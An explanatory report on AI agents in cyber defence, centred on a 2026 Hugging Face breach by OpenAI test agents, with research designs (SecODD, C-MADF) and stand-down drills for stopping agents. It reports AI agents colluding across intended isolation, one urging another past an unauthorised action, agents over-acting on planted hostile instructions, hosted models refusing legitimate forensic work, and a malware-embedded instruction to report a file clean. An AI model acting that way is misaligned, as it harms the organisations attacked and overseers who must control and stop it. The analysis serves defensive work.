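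Leaving repairs to people was probably wise. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* describes OpenSec, a test from February 2026 in which incident-response agents faced planted hostile instructions. GPT-5.2 took containment action in every episode, with a false-positive rate of 82.5%, and acted before gathering evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted in 62.5% of episodes, with a false-positive rate of 45%. All four models identified the real threat when they acted, so their weakness was a lack of restraint. Newer models may do better, but agents like these would have been a poor choice to run the repairs at Hugging Face.

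### An alarm at the weekend

The disclosure lists as an improvement that a high-severity signal now pages a responder within minutes, on any day of the week. The company's alarms very likely didn't work that way before, or it wouldn't have listed the change.

The dates point to the same weakness. The agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers on Saturday 11 July. Their last recorded action was at 14:14 UTC on Monday, after staff had cut off network access. On Thursday, Hugging Face wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". It hasn't said when a person first looked at the alert, but it was probably on Sunday or Monday. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents went from first running code on a single machine to having administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. If the alert waited from Saturday evening until Monday morning,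 staff would have seen it only after the agents had gained that access.

Accounts differ on which step failed. According to noze, several security tools produced signals, but the alerts' severity stayed too low and the signals were not linked while the attack was running. Tech Trenches writes that the system linked the signals but failed to alert the on-call team. According to the disclosure, linking the signals revealed the compromise. Perhaps the system linked them but rated the result too low to alert the team.

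If so, faster paging is only half a repair, because it applies to signals that the system has already rated as severe. SANS notes that the early probes each fell below the threshold for escalation. A little arithmetic, with invented numbers, shows how a threshold on single events can miss an attack. Suppose the odds that a given machine is under attack are 1 to 1,000, and that a certain odd event is three times as likely during an attack as on a normal day. One such event raises the odds to 3 to 1,000, which is no reason to wake anyone. Eight independent ones multiply the odds by 3⁸:

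odds = 6,561 to 1,000, or a probability of about 87%

The eighth event is no stranger than the first, so a system that rates each one separately will never page anybody, but one that keeps a running total for each machine will. The events may not be independent, though, since one badly written maintenance script could cause all eight. The operator would then wake someone for nothing, which matters little if it happens once a month but a lot if it happens every night.

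If nobody responds overnight, the system can either take a limited action, such as cutting off one processing machine, or let the attacker continue until morning. The operator has to choose between these options in advance.

### Refused as though they were the attacker

To reconstruct the attack, Hugging Face had to give its models real attack commands and malicious code. It first tried commercial models running on their suppliers' machines, but the suppliers' safeguards blocked the requests. The first disclosure didn't name the models, but Hugging Face's later timeline identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). The safeguards treated analyzing an exploit the same as launching one. Staff then finished the job with a compressed version of GLM-5.2 on the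 company's own servers.

This case doesn't quite match any of the four control failures described at the start. The instruction reached the model and came from the right people, the evidence was genuine, and the model did less than its owner allowed. But the supplier also had some control over the model, and its safeguards applied a general rule that didn't take into account what was happening at Hugging Face.

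It's hard to judge how much harm the refusals did, because Hugging Face hasn't published when they happened or how long the change of model took. If staff had already locked the attacker out, the refusals slowed the investigation but gave the agents no extra time inside. Even then, delay is risky, because a stolen password keeps working until somebody learns it was stolen and replaces it.

Refusing part of the work could be worse than refusing all of it, because the finished report may look complete if the software skips the refused events. If a company's analysis agents process 17,000 events and the model declines 5% of them, skipping them would leave 850 events out of the timeline, and these will tend to be the ones with the most openly malicious content. An operator should have the software count the refusals and pass those events to another model or a person.

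### The case for refusing

A supplier sees the text of a request and some information about the account. Cybersecurity News argues that a supplier cannot reliably tell from a prompt whether it came from a responder who pasted in an attack program or a criminal who wants to improve one. The criminal can also easily claim to be investigating an incident.

Suppose helping an attacker does 100 units of harm and helping a responder does 1 unit of good. If p is the chance that the sender is an attacker, the supplier should help only when

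(1 − p) × 1 > p × 100

which means p below about 1%. If 5 in every 100 people who send such material are attackers, the supplier does better to refuse them all, including the 95 with honest reasons.

The answer changes if attackers can easily switch to another model, because the supplier should then count only the extra harm they can do with this model compared with the next best one. If that is 10 units instead of 100, the limit rises to about 9%, and the supplier should help everyone. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, made roughly this argument after the incident, writing that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models perform without issue. He may be right about decoding a log, but the argument is much weaker for tasks where American models are clearly better, and one incident at one company doesn't show how large that difference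 is.

The incident is also evidence for safeguards. The models that attacked Hugging Face were running without OpenAI's production classifiers and with reduced refusals, because OpenAI wanted to measure their full ability. OpenAI says in its technical report that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the activity as unsafe. This is the company's own judgement, but it is plausible for an attack with thousands of steps.

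Hugging Face drew a narrower conclusion than some of its supporters. "This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models," it wrote, and it shared its experience with the suppliers. But its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that responders can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code or get their accounts flagged in the middle of an incident. He has a commercial interest in this view because his company's business is built around open models. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, considers the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is hurting defenders.

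### Hosted or self-run

Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an incident. That gives them a different kind of control:

| | Hosted model | Self-run open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop it | The operator, by no longer using it; the supplier, by refusing requests or closing the account | The operator, or an intruder who reaches the machines |
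| Who can change its limits | The supplier | The operator, or an intruder with the right access |
| Where incident data go | To the supplier | They stay on the operator's machines |
| Who maintains the safeguards | The supplier, for all its customers | The operator |

The third row mattered to Hugging Face because the attacker's logs contained working credentials. Sending the logs to another company during the break-in would have created one more place from which those credentials could leak. With GLM-5.2, none of this material left Hugging Face's systems.

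But a self-run model may be compromised in the same attack as the network it protects, which would be a common-cause failure. An attacker who controls the cluster where the model runs can switch the model off or read the investigation as it proceeds. Avoiding this takes separate machines with separate logins, which somebody has to pay for and keep up to date between attacks.

A model that refuses less isn't protected from prompt injection, either. Tech Trenches describes a malware sample from June 2025 that contained an instruction for any model reading it to report the file as clean. The security company Check Point tried two models on the sample, and both ignored the instruction. An operator that runs its own model has to do this kind of testing itself. It also has to decide who may use the model, because a model that will analyze an exploit for a responder may do the same for a dishonest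 employee.

Z.ai can't remotely disable a copy of GLM-5.2 that runs on another company's isolated servers, and it doesn't receive the data. The operator still depends on Z.ai's training, inherits any flaws or hidden behaviour in the model, and needs somebody to release a successor. American companies have started to work on alternatives. Nvidia has launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, which according to The Stack includes Microsoft and dozens of other businesses but not AWS or Google Cloud.

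Few companies could have improvised as Hugging Face did. Its business is hosting models, and it had the hardware and engineers. Tech Trenches argues that for most others the harder part is the software that connects the model to the company's logs, alarms and identity system. It cites a benchmark from the security company Semgrep in which the same model cost 62 cents per real flaw found with one set of tools and $72.55 with another. A hospital that downloads GLM-5.2 on the night of an attack will still have to build those connections.

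### Access for verified defenders

Suppliers can also check who is asking. Suppose vetting reduces the share of attackers in the calculation above from 5% to 0.1%. The expected harm from helping falls from 5 units to 0.1, while the expected good stays close to 1, so the supplier should help even if attackers couldn't get help elsewhere.

OpenAI said on 21 July that it had brought Hugging Face into its Trusted Access for Cyber programme and was helping the company's teams use OpenAI's models to improve their defences. It also encouraged other defenders to apply, but the announcement included no deadline for decisions and no emergency route for a company already under attack.

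These programmes predate the incident. According to Tech Trenches, OpenAI started its own in February 2026 and in April added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version that refuses fewer requests and will reverse-engineer compiled programs. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets vetted applicants use its models for a category of high-risk work that its safeguards otherwise block. In April, Anthropic also gave a dozen launch partners and more than 40 other organisations access to its more powerful Mythos-class models through Project Glasswing. So this route existed in July, but it helps only companies that have been approved before they need the model.

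Verification also makes an account worth stealing. An intruder who takes over a vetted responder's login gets a model that will help with attacks, and looks like a trusted customer to the supplier. The more freedom a supplier gives an account, the more reason it has to monitor that account closely, and this monitoring could again lead it to block a real responder during an attack.

For that reason Lee puts more trust in a model that the defender has already tested: "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." The test can be simple. A security team could give the commands and malicious files from an old incident to both its usual model and the replacement, and count each model's refusals. It should do this from the account and machines that the night shift would use, since a model that works only from one engineer's laptop won't help when she is off duty.

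## SecODD and C-MADF: two research designs for bounded autonomy

Hugging Face left its repairs to people. An operator who wants an AI defender to contain an attack while staff are asleep must decide beforehand what it may do on its own, and state this precisely enough for software to enforce. Two research designs from 2026 attempt this. *SecODD*, published in October, has people declare the limits, while C-MADF, published in April, learns part of them from past data.

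*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework for using AI to build, defend and test software, sets two conditions for bounded autonomy. The permitted actions must be reversible, with limited consequences, and a person must be able to veto or halt them in real time. Listing the permitted actions takes a lot of work, but guaranteeing the veto during an attack is harder.

### Limits borrowed from self-driving cars

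The makers of a self-driving car specify its operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which it may drive itself. If that domain is dry motorways in daylight, the car is outside it once snow starts to fall, even if it is still steering well, so it has to hand over to a driver or stop safely.

SecODD applies this idea to each action of an AI defender. The defender may act only if four conditions hold at once:

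permitted = listed asset AND allowed time AND allowed data sensitivity AND listed response

Operators declare a separate set for each playbook, which is a prepared series of steps for one kind of attack. For the cloud provider with the stolen account, part of the declaration might look like this (the entries are invented):

| Playbook | Assets | Times | Data | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen login | All accounts | Always | Any | End open sessions |
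| Infected laptop | Office laptops | Always | Internal | Isolate for one hour |
| Ransomware | File servers | Outside announced maintenance | Up to confidential | Isolate one server |

The defender may not suspend the account that administrators need to recover the network, however suspicious the account looks, because no row permits that action.

SecODD reverses the rule in Microsoft Defender, which may contain a new payment server unless somebody exempts it. A defender that follows SecODD would leave the server alone until somebody listed it, even while an intruder was using it.

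The permitted set is combined with four control states:

| State | What the defender does | With the stolen account |
|---|---|---|
| s₀, advice | Recommends a response | Suggests suspending the engineer |
| s₁, reversible action | Takes steps that staff can easily undo | Ends her sessions |
| s₂, high-impact action | Takes steps that could disrupt many people, while a person can still intervene | Replaces every engineer's credentials |
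| s₃, halt | Stops acting | Leaves the case to staff |

The defender can change state during an incident. For example, if it loses access to the calendar of planned maintenance, it should switch from taking reversible actions to only giving advice. These states are more useful than a single autonomy level for the whole product because they allow the defender's authority to shrink when its information gets worse.

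### The chance that a person can step in

SecODD requires a number to support the claim that a human supervises the defender. This number, P_int, is the probability that a qualified person overrides an action within the time allowed.

Suppose three things have to go right. The channel to the defender works 98% of the time, the analyst on duty responds in time in 90% of cases, and 80% of those responses are correct. If these are independent:

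P_int = 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.80 ≈ 0.71

Each figure looks respectable alone, yet nearly three in ten wrong actions would go ahead. Now suppose an attacker floods the console with traffic, so that the channel works only 60% of the time:

P_int = 0.60 × 0.90 × 0.80 ≈ 0.43

The calculation also helps an operator decide what to improve. On an ordinary day, perfect judgement would raise P_int from 0.71 to 0.88, while a perfect channel would barely change it. During the attack, an analyst who always responded in time would raise it only from 0.43 to 0.48, but a backup channel that restored 98% availability would bring it back to 0.71. An operator who considered only ordinary days would spend money on training and leave the channel unchanged.

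Assuming independence is optimistic, because an attacker who can disrupt the console may also be able to plant false evidence, which would worsen the analyst's judgement at the same time. If correct responses fall to 50%, P_int drops to 0.27.

P_int depends just as much on the time allowed for an override. If a defender replaces all credentials in one second, no analyst can stop it in time, so P_int is practically zero unless the defender waits for approval first. If it isolates a laptop for an hour, the operator might allow ten minutes for an override, because the interruption does little harm. P_int therefore differs between playbooks, even for the same analyst.

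P_int leaves out the harm a person does by cancelling a correct action. Suppose the defender proposes 50 high-impact actions in a year, of which 45 are right and 5 are wrong, and the analyst judges both kinds correctly 80% of the time. With the channel working normally, the analyst stops about 3.5 of the wrong actions but also cancels about 8 of the right ones:

45 × 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.20 ≈ 7.9

Whether this is a good trade depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. An operator could reduce mistakes of the second kind by letting a temporary containment continue while the analyst is unsure, instead of making the analyst choose between full approval and cancellation.

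### A file migration that looks like ransomware

SecODD applies its checks to two hypothetical failures. In the first, staff have approved a bulk file transfer, but the defender mistakes it for ransomware and isolates a server that customers depend on.

The defender was in the reversible-action state, and the checks on evidence, override and rollback all pass. The audit still finds that it acted outside its permitted set, because nobody had recorded the migration window there. This finding relies on hindsight. During the migration, a program comparing the action with the declared limits would probably have found nothing wrong, since the limits didn't include it. The failure also shows that a reversible action can do serious damage, because customers lose service until somebody reverses it.

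The audit then divides responsibility among three parties. The operator had not passed its planned changes to the defender, the supplier's detector was too sensitive to changes in its data, and the infrastructure provider had to deliver logs good enough to serve as evidence.

SecODD proposes that the defender should be limited to giving advice whenever it lacks information about planned changes. Under the proposal, the defender would also need two independent signs of ransomware before isolating a server, and it would lose its authority over a class of critical machines after repeated false alarms on them.

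These are sensible repairs, but an attacker could exploit the first one. An intruder who cuts the connection to the maintenance calendar would limit the defender to giving advice without touching its off switch, so losing that connection should raise its own alarm. The second repair works only if a migration wouldn't cause both signs. Mass rewriting of files and heavy disk use wouldn't be enough together, because both are normal during a migration, but a ransom note would help distinguish an attack.

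### A wrong clock and a mass lockout

In the second scenario, a phone and a server each calculate a one-time login code from a shared secret and the current time. If maintenance leaves the server's clock several minutes off, the server rejects correct codes.

In SecODD's example, the defender mistakes a burst of failed logins for criminals trying stolen passwords in bulk. It has permission to revoke credentials across the whole organisation, so it does, locking everyone out before it asks for human help.

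The audit finds four gaps: the defender had no signal for maintenance, nobody had tested it with a drifting clock, the request for help came too late, and there was no cap on how many accounts it could affect. This time the action fails the check on human intervention as well as the check on the permitted set, and the defender loses its authority to take such actions.

SecODD would remove organisation-wide revocation from the defender's default powers. Any action of this rank on the identity system would then need approval from both the security operations centre's supervisor and the identity system's owner. Lazer and colleagues cite earlier research that similarly concluded that irreversible actions need explicit limits on who may authorise them, auditable logs and clear escalation rules.

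While the clock is wrong or maintenance is under way, the defender would have to switch to only giving advice, or halt. The mass revocation would be replaced by milder measures, such as slowing login attempts, blocking only the suspicious sources or asking for further proof of identity. A defender that can only advise or has halted can't apply these measures itself, so staff or simple fixed rules would presumably have to.

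The further proof of identity must not be another time-based code, because the server would reject that too while its clock is wrong. If the two approvers also log in with time-based codes, the clock fault that triggers the lockout will keep them from logging in to refuse it. At least one approver therefore needs a login that doesn't depend on the server's clock, such as a physical security key.

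### A score for accountability

SecODD summarises an audit in a score called L. One term, with the weight α, increases it when the defender acted outside its permitted set. Another, with the weight β, increases it when people had no proper chance to intervene. A third weight, γ, doesn't affect the comparison of these two scenarios. In simplified form:

L = α × (outside the permitted set) + β × (no timely intervention)

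If α is 3 and β is 2, and each bracket is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the migration scores 3 and the lockout scores 5.

These numbers don't measure the size of the loss. Even if the isolated server had cost the company a million euros and staff had ended the lockout within five minutes, the lockout would still score higher because more safeguards failed. SecODD states that L is not a damages function. L helps an auditor see which duties somebody neglected, but a court deciding on compensation would also need to know who lost what, and why.

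SecODD lists conditions that an operator could meet to show that it took due care, and calls this list a Mitigation Safe Harbor. It relates its framework to South Korean AI guidance but describes this as an operational mapping, not a legal one. An operator that met every condition would have good evidence of care but would not automatically be protected from a lawsuit.

### Logs, rollback and halting

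SecODD has four engineering requirements. Apart from human approval, they concern logs, rollback and the halt state.

The logs must show whether anyone has altered them. A common method adds to each entry a short code calculated from the previous entry, so changing one entry breaks all the later codes. SecODD also ties the records to the software versions in use, a detail missing from Microsoft's description of its containment records. An intruder who can't rewrite a log unnoticed may still be able to delete its latest entries, so a second system should keep a copy.

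Operators also need to rehearse rollback. If the defender has revoked 20,000 people's credentials and the help desk needs five minutes for each person, recovery takes about 1,670 hours of work, or a full week for 42 people. A written procedure could easily list the action as reversible without showing how long recovery takes. Operators would find out within a day by rehearsing with 100 accounts.

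SecODD requires two separate channels for the halt state, so that staff can stop the defender through one if the other is down. This helps only if no single fault or attack can disable both, which is something to test in the stand-down drill.

SecODD's designers evaluated it only on paper, by writing the two scenarios and working out which checks pass and which fail. They report no false-alarm rate, no measured P_int and no results from a deployed system. They acknowledge that the thresholds and weights still need adjusting for each sector, using override drills, records of real incidents, and data from defenders that make decisions without carrying them out. So far, SecODD shows that an auditor could ask these questions about a failure, but nobody has shown that a defender built this way fails less often.

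### Learning which evidence must come first

*Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) describes the Causal Multi-Agent Decision Framework (C-MADF). While SecODD limits which actions a defender may take and where, C-MADF limits their order, so that the defender can't take a disruptive step before collecting the evidence for it.

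The system first learns a causal model from past records. Suppose a nightly backup increases both disk activity and network traffic. A causal model is meant to represent that the backup causes both. A model based only on correlations captures just that the two rise together, so an attacker who adds false entries to one of the logs can make a normal night look like data theft.

To learn this, the software first links every pair of variables. It then removes the link between any two that are unrelated once it has accounted for other variables. For example, it removes the link between disk activity and network traffic after accounting for the backup. Further rules determine the direction of many of the remaining links.

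C-MADF combines the causal model with a human-written list of investigation stages, such as alert, evidence gathering, containment and resolution, to produce a roadmap of permitted steps between stages. The defender can choose from 18 actions, but at each stage the software gives any action that isn't on the roadmap a probability of zero. The defender therefore can't go straight from the first alert to declaring the threat resolved. Where the software assigns lower confidence to a link, it permits the step but monitors it more closely and may ask a person.

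Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on how often the roadmap permits a wrong step. If each step has at most a probability ρ of being one that the true causes wouldn't allow, then:

expected wrong steps in an investigation of T steps ≤ ρ × T

With ρ at 2% and ten steps, the bound is 0.2, or at most one wrong step in every five investigations on average. The mathematics is simple and correct, but an operator would need the true causal model to measure ρ, and nobody has it. The researchers acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the quality of the learned model and does not prove the whole system safe.

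### Two policies that disagree

Two decision policies choose among the permitted steps. The Blue policy earns most of its reward for stopping threats. The Red policy is more cautious, and earns its reward for opposing disruptive actions that lack evidence. (Security staff usually call a simulated attacker the red team, but here Red doesn't attack anything.)

The system then measures how far the policies differ. Suppose Blue gives a 70% probability to isolating a machine and 30% to collecting more evidence, while Red gives 20% and 80%. One of the measures that Zhang and colleagues suggest adds up the differences and halves the total:

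divergence = (|0.70 − 0.20| + |0.30 − 0.80|) / 2 = 0.50

If the operator has set the limit at 0.30, the system suspends automatic action and refers the decision to a person. It also does so when a second score is too low. This score combines the clarity of the explanation, the coverage of past evidence and the system's confidence.

Disagreement between the two policies is a useful warning, but they can also agree and both be wrong. They train separately and have different rewards, but they receive the same data and have the same network design. If an attacker's false data misleads both in the same way, the divergence is small and the defender acts without asking a human. Zhang and colleagues recognise this risk and suggest using different kinds of model for the two policies.

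The C-MADF paper also gives an example of a safety rule that a program could check: whenever uncertainty is high, the system eventually asks a person. "Eventually" could mean after the attack is over. The paper describes a stricter version with a time limit, which is closer to SecODD's P_int but covers only the request for help, not whether anyone answers and decides correctly.

### Results on recorded traffic

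Zhang and colleagues tested C-MADF on CICIoT2023, a public dataset of normal and hostile traffic from internet-connected devices in a laboratory. They compared it with three recent attack detectors, two based on neural networks and one on decision trees, using the same data and features. They then removed parts of C-MADF to see what each contributed. The results are averages over three runs:

| System | False-positive rate | Recall (share of attacks detected) | Precision |
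|---|---|---|---|
| DUGAT-LSTM | 11.2% | 90.5% | 97.9% |
| BiLSTM IDS | 9.7% | 91.5% | 98.2% |
| Hybrid Weighted-XGBoost | 8.4% | 94.1% | 98.5% |
| **C-MADF** | **1.8%** | **96.1%** | **99.7%** |
| C-MADF without the causal model | 59.4% | 95.9% | 90.3% |
| C-MADF without Red | 21.2% | 96.3% | 96.3% |
| C-MADF without Blue | 25.1% | 97.2% | 95.7% |

C-MADF raised far fewer false alarms than the other detectors and caught more attacks, so it didn't avoid false alarms simply by rarely raising alerts. The causal model evidently matters a great deal. But with any one part removed, C-MADF raised more false alarms than all three of its competitors, which suggests that it depends heavily on every part working. Oddly, recall rose slightly without Blue, which the researchers credit with keeping the system sensitive to attacks.

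The precision of 99.7% needs even more care, because the published rates imply that attacks made up about 85% of the test data. Real networks are nothing like this. Take the earlier company with 10,000 machines, 2 of them compromised, and apply C-MADF's rates once to each machine:

correct alarms = 2 × 0.961 ≈ 1.9

false alarms = 9,998 × 0.018 ≈ 180

Precision falls to about 1%. It might be higher in a real deployment, because the defender could gather more evidence before isolating anything, or lower, because it would examine each machine many times a day. Either way, a false-positive rate of 1.8% is a big improvement on 8.4% but still far too high for unattended containment on most networks.

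The experiment measured whether C-MADF sorted recorded traffic correctly into attack and normal. It didn't isolate real machines, and no human supervisors took part. The results also don't show how often the system would have asked for help. If it raised 1,000 alerts a day and escalated 10% of them, analysts who spent ten minutes on each escalated alert would need almost 17 hours to review a day's worth.

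Zhang and colleagues suggest grouping related requests, capping the number each analyst receives per shift, and deferring the less risky ones to a later review. This would protect the analysts' attention, but an attacker could exploit the cap by provoking enough alarming requests to fill it, hoping that the important one is deferred.

The design assumes a limited attacker, who can distort some incoming data and a small part of the historical records. It also assumes that at least one data source stays uncorrupted and that the attacker can't get into C-MADF itself. These are normal assumptions for a study of false data, but they exclude an intruder who has stolen an administrator's account and wants to switch the defender off. There have been no live trials. Zhang and colleagues say the system would need tests with production logs and simulated attackers, and they present their results as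 support for a design principle, not as evidence that the system is ready for use.

### What government agencies advise

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* offers a more practical comparison. CISA, the US agency for cybersecurity and infrastructure, published this voluntary guidance in December 2025 with partner agencies from the United States and six other countries. Operational technology means computers that control physical equipment, such as pumps, dams and traffic lights. The guidance covers all uses of AI around such equipment and mentions autonomous defence only briefly, so parts of it fit a cloud provider less well.

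| | SecODD | C-MADF | CISA guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limits | The operator, for each playbook | People write the stages; software learns which evidence comes first | The owner and operator, working with suppliers |
| When a person decides | Before high-impact actions | When the policies disagree or the system's score is low | On critical decisions, and where AI actively controls equipment |
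| If the AI is unreliable | It drops to advice or halts | It asks a person | Conventional automation or manual operation takes over |
| Evidence of performance | Two scenarios on paper | One laboratory dataset | None reported |

The most important difference, in the third row, is what protects the network once the AI is stopped. SecODD's halt state stops a bad defender, but the network still needs protection afterwards. CISA tells operators to set thresholds at which a process returns to a system without AI, and to include ways of bypassing or replacing the AI in their incident plans. Under this approach, the operator would keep some simple blocking rules and a trained night shift ready to take over. CISA also warns that people who rely heavily on AI lose their manual skills, so the operator has to practise running the defence without it occasionally.

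CISA advises operators to find out how false alarms compare with the number of real events. C-MADF's precision figure fails this check on a typical network. CISA also recommends that logs identify the AI separately from human users, which would let investigators see at once whether an analyst or the AI suspended an account.

The guidance is stricter with suppliers than either research design is. Under it, operators should demand control over when AI features are on or off, and ask whether a product can work without a constant connection to the supplier's cloud. A Microsoft customer who has to open a support case to turn off automatic attack disruption does not fully control when that feature is on.

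The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with CISA and other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, is more cautious still. It advises organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and to have agents stop and ask a person when they are uncertain. Read strictly, this rules out most of what SecODD calls high-impact action, and perhaps the automatic isolation of any important server. But the guidance also describes human approval for high-stakes actions, so the agencies apparently expect some organisations to go further. Stopping when uncertain is riskier for an AI defender than for an agent that files invoices, because the attacker carries on in the meantime.

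### Keeping the limits up to date

A permitted set describes a network on the day somebody wrote it. Suppose a company replaces 2% of its machines each month and nobody updates the list for a year:

0.98¹² ≈ 0.78

About 22% of the machines in use are missing from the list, so a defender that follows SecODD can't contain an attack on them. Outdated entries can be more dangerous than missing ones. If staff turn a test server into a payment server but leave its entry unchanged, the defender still has permission to isolate it at any hour.

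Under SecODD, the operator declares the set and sorts actions by risk. In its proposal for South Korea, a national or sectoral expert body would define the general profile. That division makes sense because an outside body can decide that mass revocation needs two approvers, but it can't know when a company starts using a server for payments. Within the company, whoever approves a network change should probably have to update the defender's limits before the change takes effect.

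The company could instead update the list automatically from its inventory of machines, but then anyone who can edit the inventory could change what the defender may do. An intruder might remove a server from it to leave that server unprotected, or relabel a payment server as a laptop to make the defender isolate it. The defender must not be able to widen its own limits, and the Australian Signals Directorate advises against letting agents change their own privileges. It also warns that attackers can exploit a permission checked only at start-up, so the defender should check the current list before every action.

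C-MADF updates its causal model from new data. Zhang and colleagues suggest doing this weekly for stable industrial networks and daily, or after a marked change, for office networks. The new model would first run alongside the old one, and the operator would adopt it only if it passed tests. These checks would catch sudden errors, but an attacker who introduces small distortions over several months might cause each new model to accept slightly more than the last. Comparing every new model with a trusted one from a year ago, as well as with last week's, would make such slow changes easier to notice.

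Automatic learning also doesn't update C-MADF's investigation stages, which people wrote. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this limits how well the system adapts to new kinds of attack. They propose that analysts review new incidents and add steps to the roadmap, so somebody has to experience a new kind of attack before the roadmap can be updated for it.

When an attack falls outside the limits, both designs mostly turn to a person. This is reasonable for an accident, such as the wrong clock, but an attacker can look for a target that isn't on the list, choose an unfamiliar method, and strike at a weekend, when an analyst is less likely to answer in time. If the attacker also disrupts the console, P_int may be lowest when the defender most depends on it.

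An operator could prepare for this by permitting one mild response on every machine, listed or not. The defender might block a machine's new outgoing connections for 15 minutes and wake the analyst on duty. This would interrupt a theft of data without cutting off the customers who connect to the machine. But the block could stop sales on a payment server that has to contact a bank for each one, so the operator would have to find such machines in advance and give them a different default.

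## The stand-down drill: testing whether a defender can be stopped under attack

SecODD and C-MADF describe when a defender should halt or hand over to a person, but neither was tested by ordering a working defender to halt and checking that it did. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* (November 2026) proposes such a test, called a stand-down drill. An organisation orders its agents to stop, then verifies that they can no longer access systems and have ceased all activity. It runs the drill with the agents working as a team, and gives them no access to its systems until it is sure they will obey.

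Checking an agent's activity and checking its access catch different failures. An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that connects the model to files, accounts and tools. When staff tell the agent to stop, the model may acknowledge the order while the harness is still running a command issued a minute earlier. Or the agent may stop but keep a working password, so it can start again.

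The proposal covers all kinds of AI agents. An AI defender needs a harder drill, because an attacker may interfere with the order to stop and the network still needs protection after the defender has shut down.

### Stopping twenty agents in the middle of a job

In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky describes a drill for companies that run broadband networks. An employee gives a test agent several harmless simulated changes to make, some of them queued for later, and withdraws its permission halfway through, because an agent with nothing to do is easy to stop.

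A cloud provider could extend this to a team of 20 defending agents. It builds a copy of its network, has a tester play the thief with the engineer's stolen account, and orders the agents to stop ten minutes into their response:

| Step | What staff do | What they should find |
|---|---|---|
| Stop order | Order every agent to stop | No agent issues a command after the deadline |
| Credentials | Revoke the agents' passwords, keys and tokens | Each old credential fails when staff try it |
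| Processes | End the agents' programs and any tasks they delegated | Nothing is still running on any machine |
| Unfinished actions | List everything queued or half done | Each action ends as planned: completed, cancelled or reversed |
| Restart | Reboot the machines and let scheduled jobs run | No agent starts without new approval |
| Protection | Let the tester continue the attack | Staff and simple blocking rules still catch it |

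The provider should judge the stop order by how long the slowest agent takes to stop. If 19 agents stop after two seconds and one carries on for ten minutes, the average stopping time is about 32 seconds, which hides the ten-minute delay. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article about military systems, also warns against averages that conceal a missed safety deadline.

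An agent may keep its access for most of an hour after staff disable its account, because many services issue tokens that work for an hour or so without further checks. Staff therefore have to try the old credentials themselves to confirm that they no longer work. SANS similarly asks companies when they last replaced every credential for real rather than on paper.

The stop also has to reach any agents or programs that received delegated work. If it can't, staff may have to cut connections. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises that emergency controls may need to restrict network access and interrupt the links between agents and the machines that run their models. An agent cut off from its model can't make new decisions, but a script it started earlier can keep running. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI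 Systems* reports that the centre published this as interim advice on 20 August and is still writing formal guidance.

Unfinished actions need the most thought. Gulf News gives the example of an agent that has already sent a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the payment. With a defender, cancelling pending actions can be a mistake. If the defender isolates a laptop for an hour and schedules the release in its own queue, clearing that queue leaves the laptop isolated indefinitely. The laptop itself or a separate timer should end the isolation instead.

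The drill needs to check whether the defender restarts after being stopped, because cloud systems routinely restart programs that stop unexpectedly. These systems can't distinguish an emergency stop from a crash unless staff record the stop somewhere the systems check.

During the last step, the tester keeps trying to copy customers' data. If nobody notices for an hour, the provider can stop the AI, but not safely. This is another reason to practise working without the AI, as Eurasia Review recommends.

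A defender that stopped for anybody would do well on most of this. The provider therefore also has to send false orders, perhaps from an ordinary user's account, or in a planted log entry claiming that the drill has begun. Tsipursky suggests hiding a hostile instruction in a document that the agent has to summarise. The defender should obey every genuine order and ignore every false one. (Only a second approver is likely to catch an order from a stolen administrator's account.)

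### What testing agents one at a time would miss

Testing the 20 agents separately would be simpler, but it wouldn't show what they can do together. The clearest evidence comes from the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep separate communicated with one another, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. (METR is a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems.)

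The agents reached milestones they couldn't have reached alone, often because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. This behaviour can't appear when an agent is tested by itself, because it has no other agents to help. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) likewise concludes that the agents got much further by pooling their work than any one of them might have alone.

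The agents also influenced one another's decisions about whether to continue. OpenAI describes one agent that paused over an action it recognised as unauthorised. Another agent then told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. Messages like this may conflict with a human's stop order, so a drill should include them.

METR's figures are approximate. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI in total, lacked a small fraction of the communications, and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The case is also limited evidence about whether agents can be stopped. Nobody ordered these agents to stop during the attack, because OpenAI didn't yet know about it, so their cooperation doesn't show that they would have disobeyed. They also had reduced safeguards, which a company's defender normally wouldn't have.

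Even agents that never communicate are harder to stop in large numbers. If each one independently fails to stop once in 1,000 orders, the chance that at least one of 20 carries on is about 2%. For 1,200 agents it is much higher:

1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.70

One remaining agent could undo much of the stop if it has permission to start new agents or holds passwords that the others shared with it. Ordinary scheduling software may also treat a stopped agent as a crashed one and give its job to another agent. The provider should first stop a single agent and check that no other agent takes over its task, then stop half the team, then all of it.

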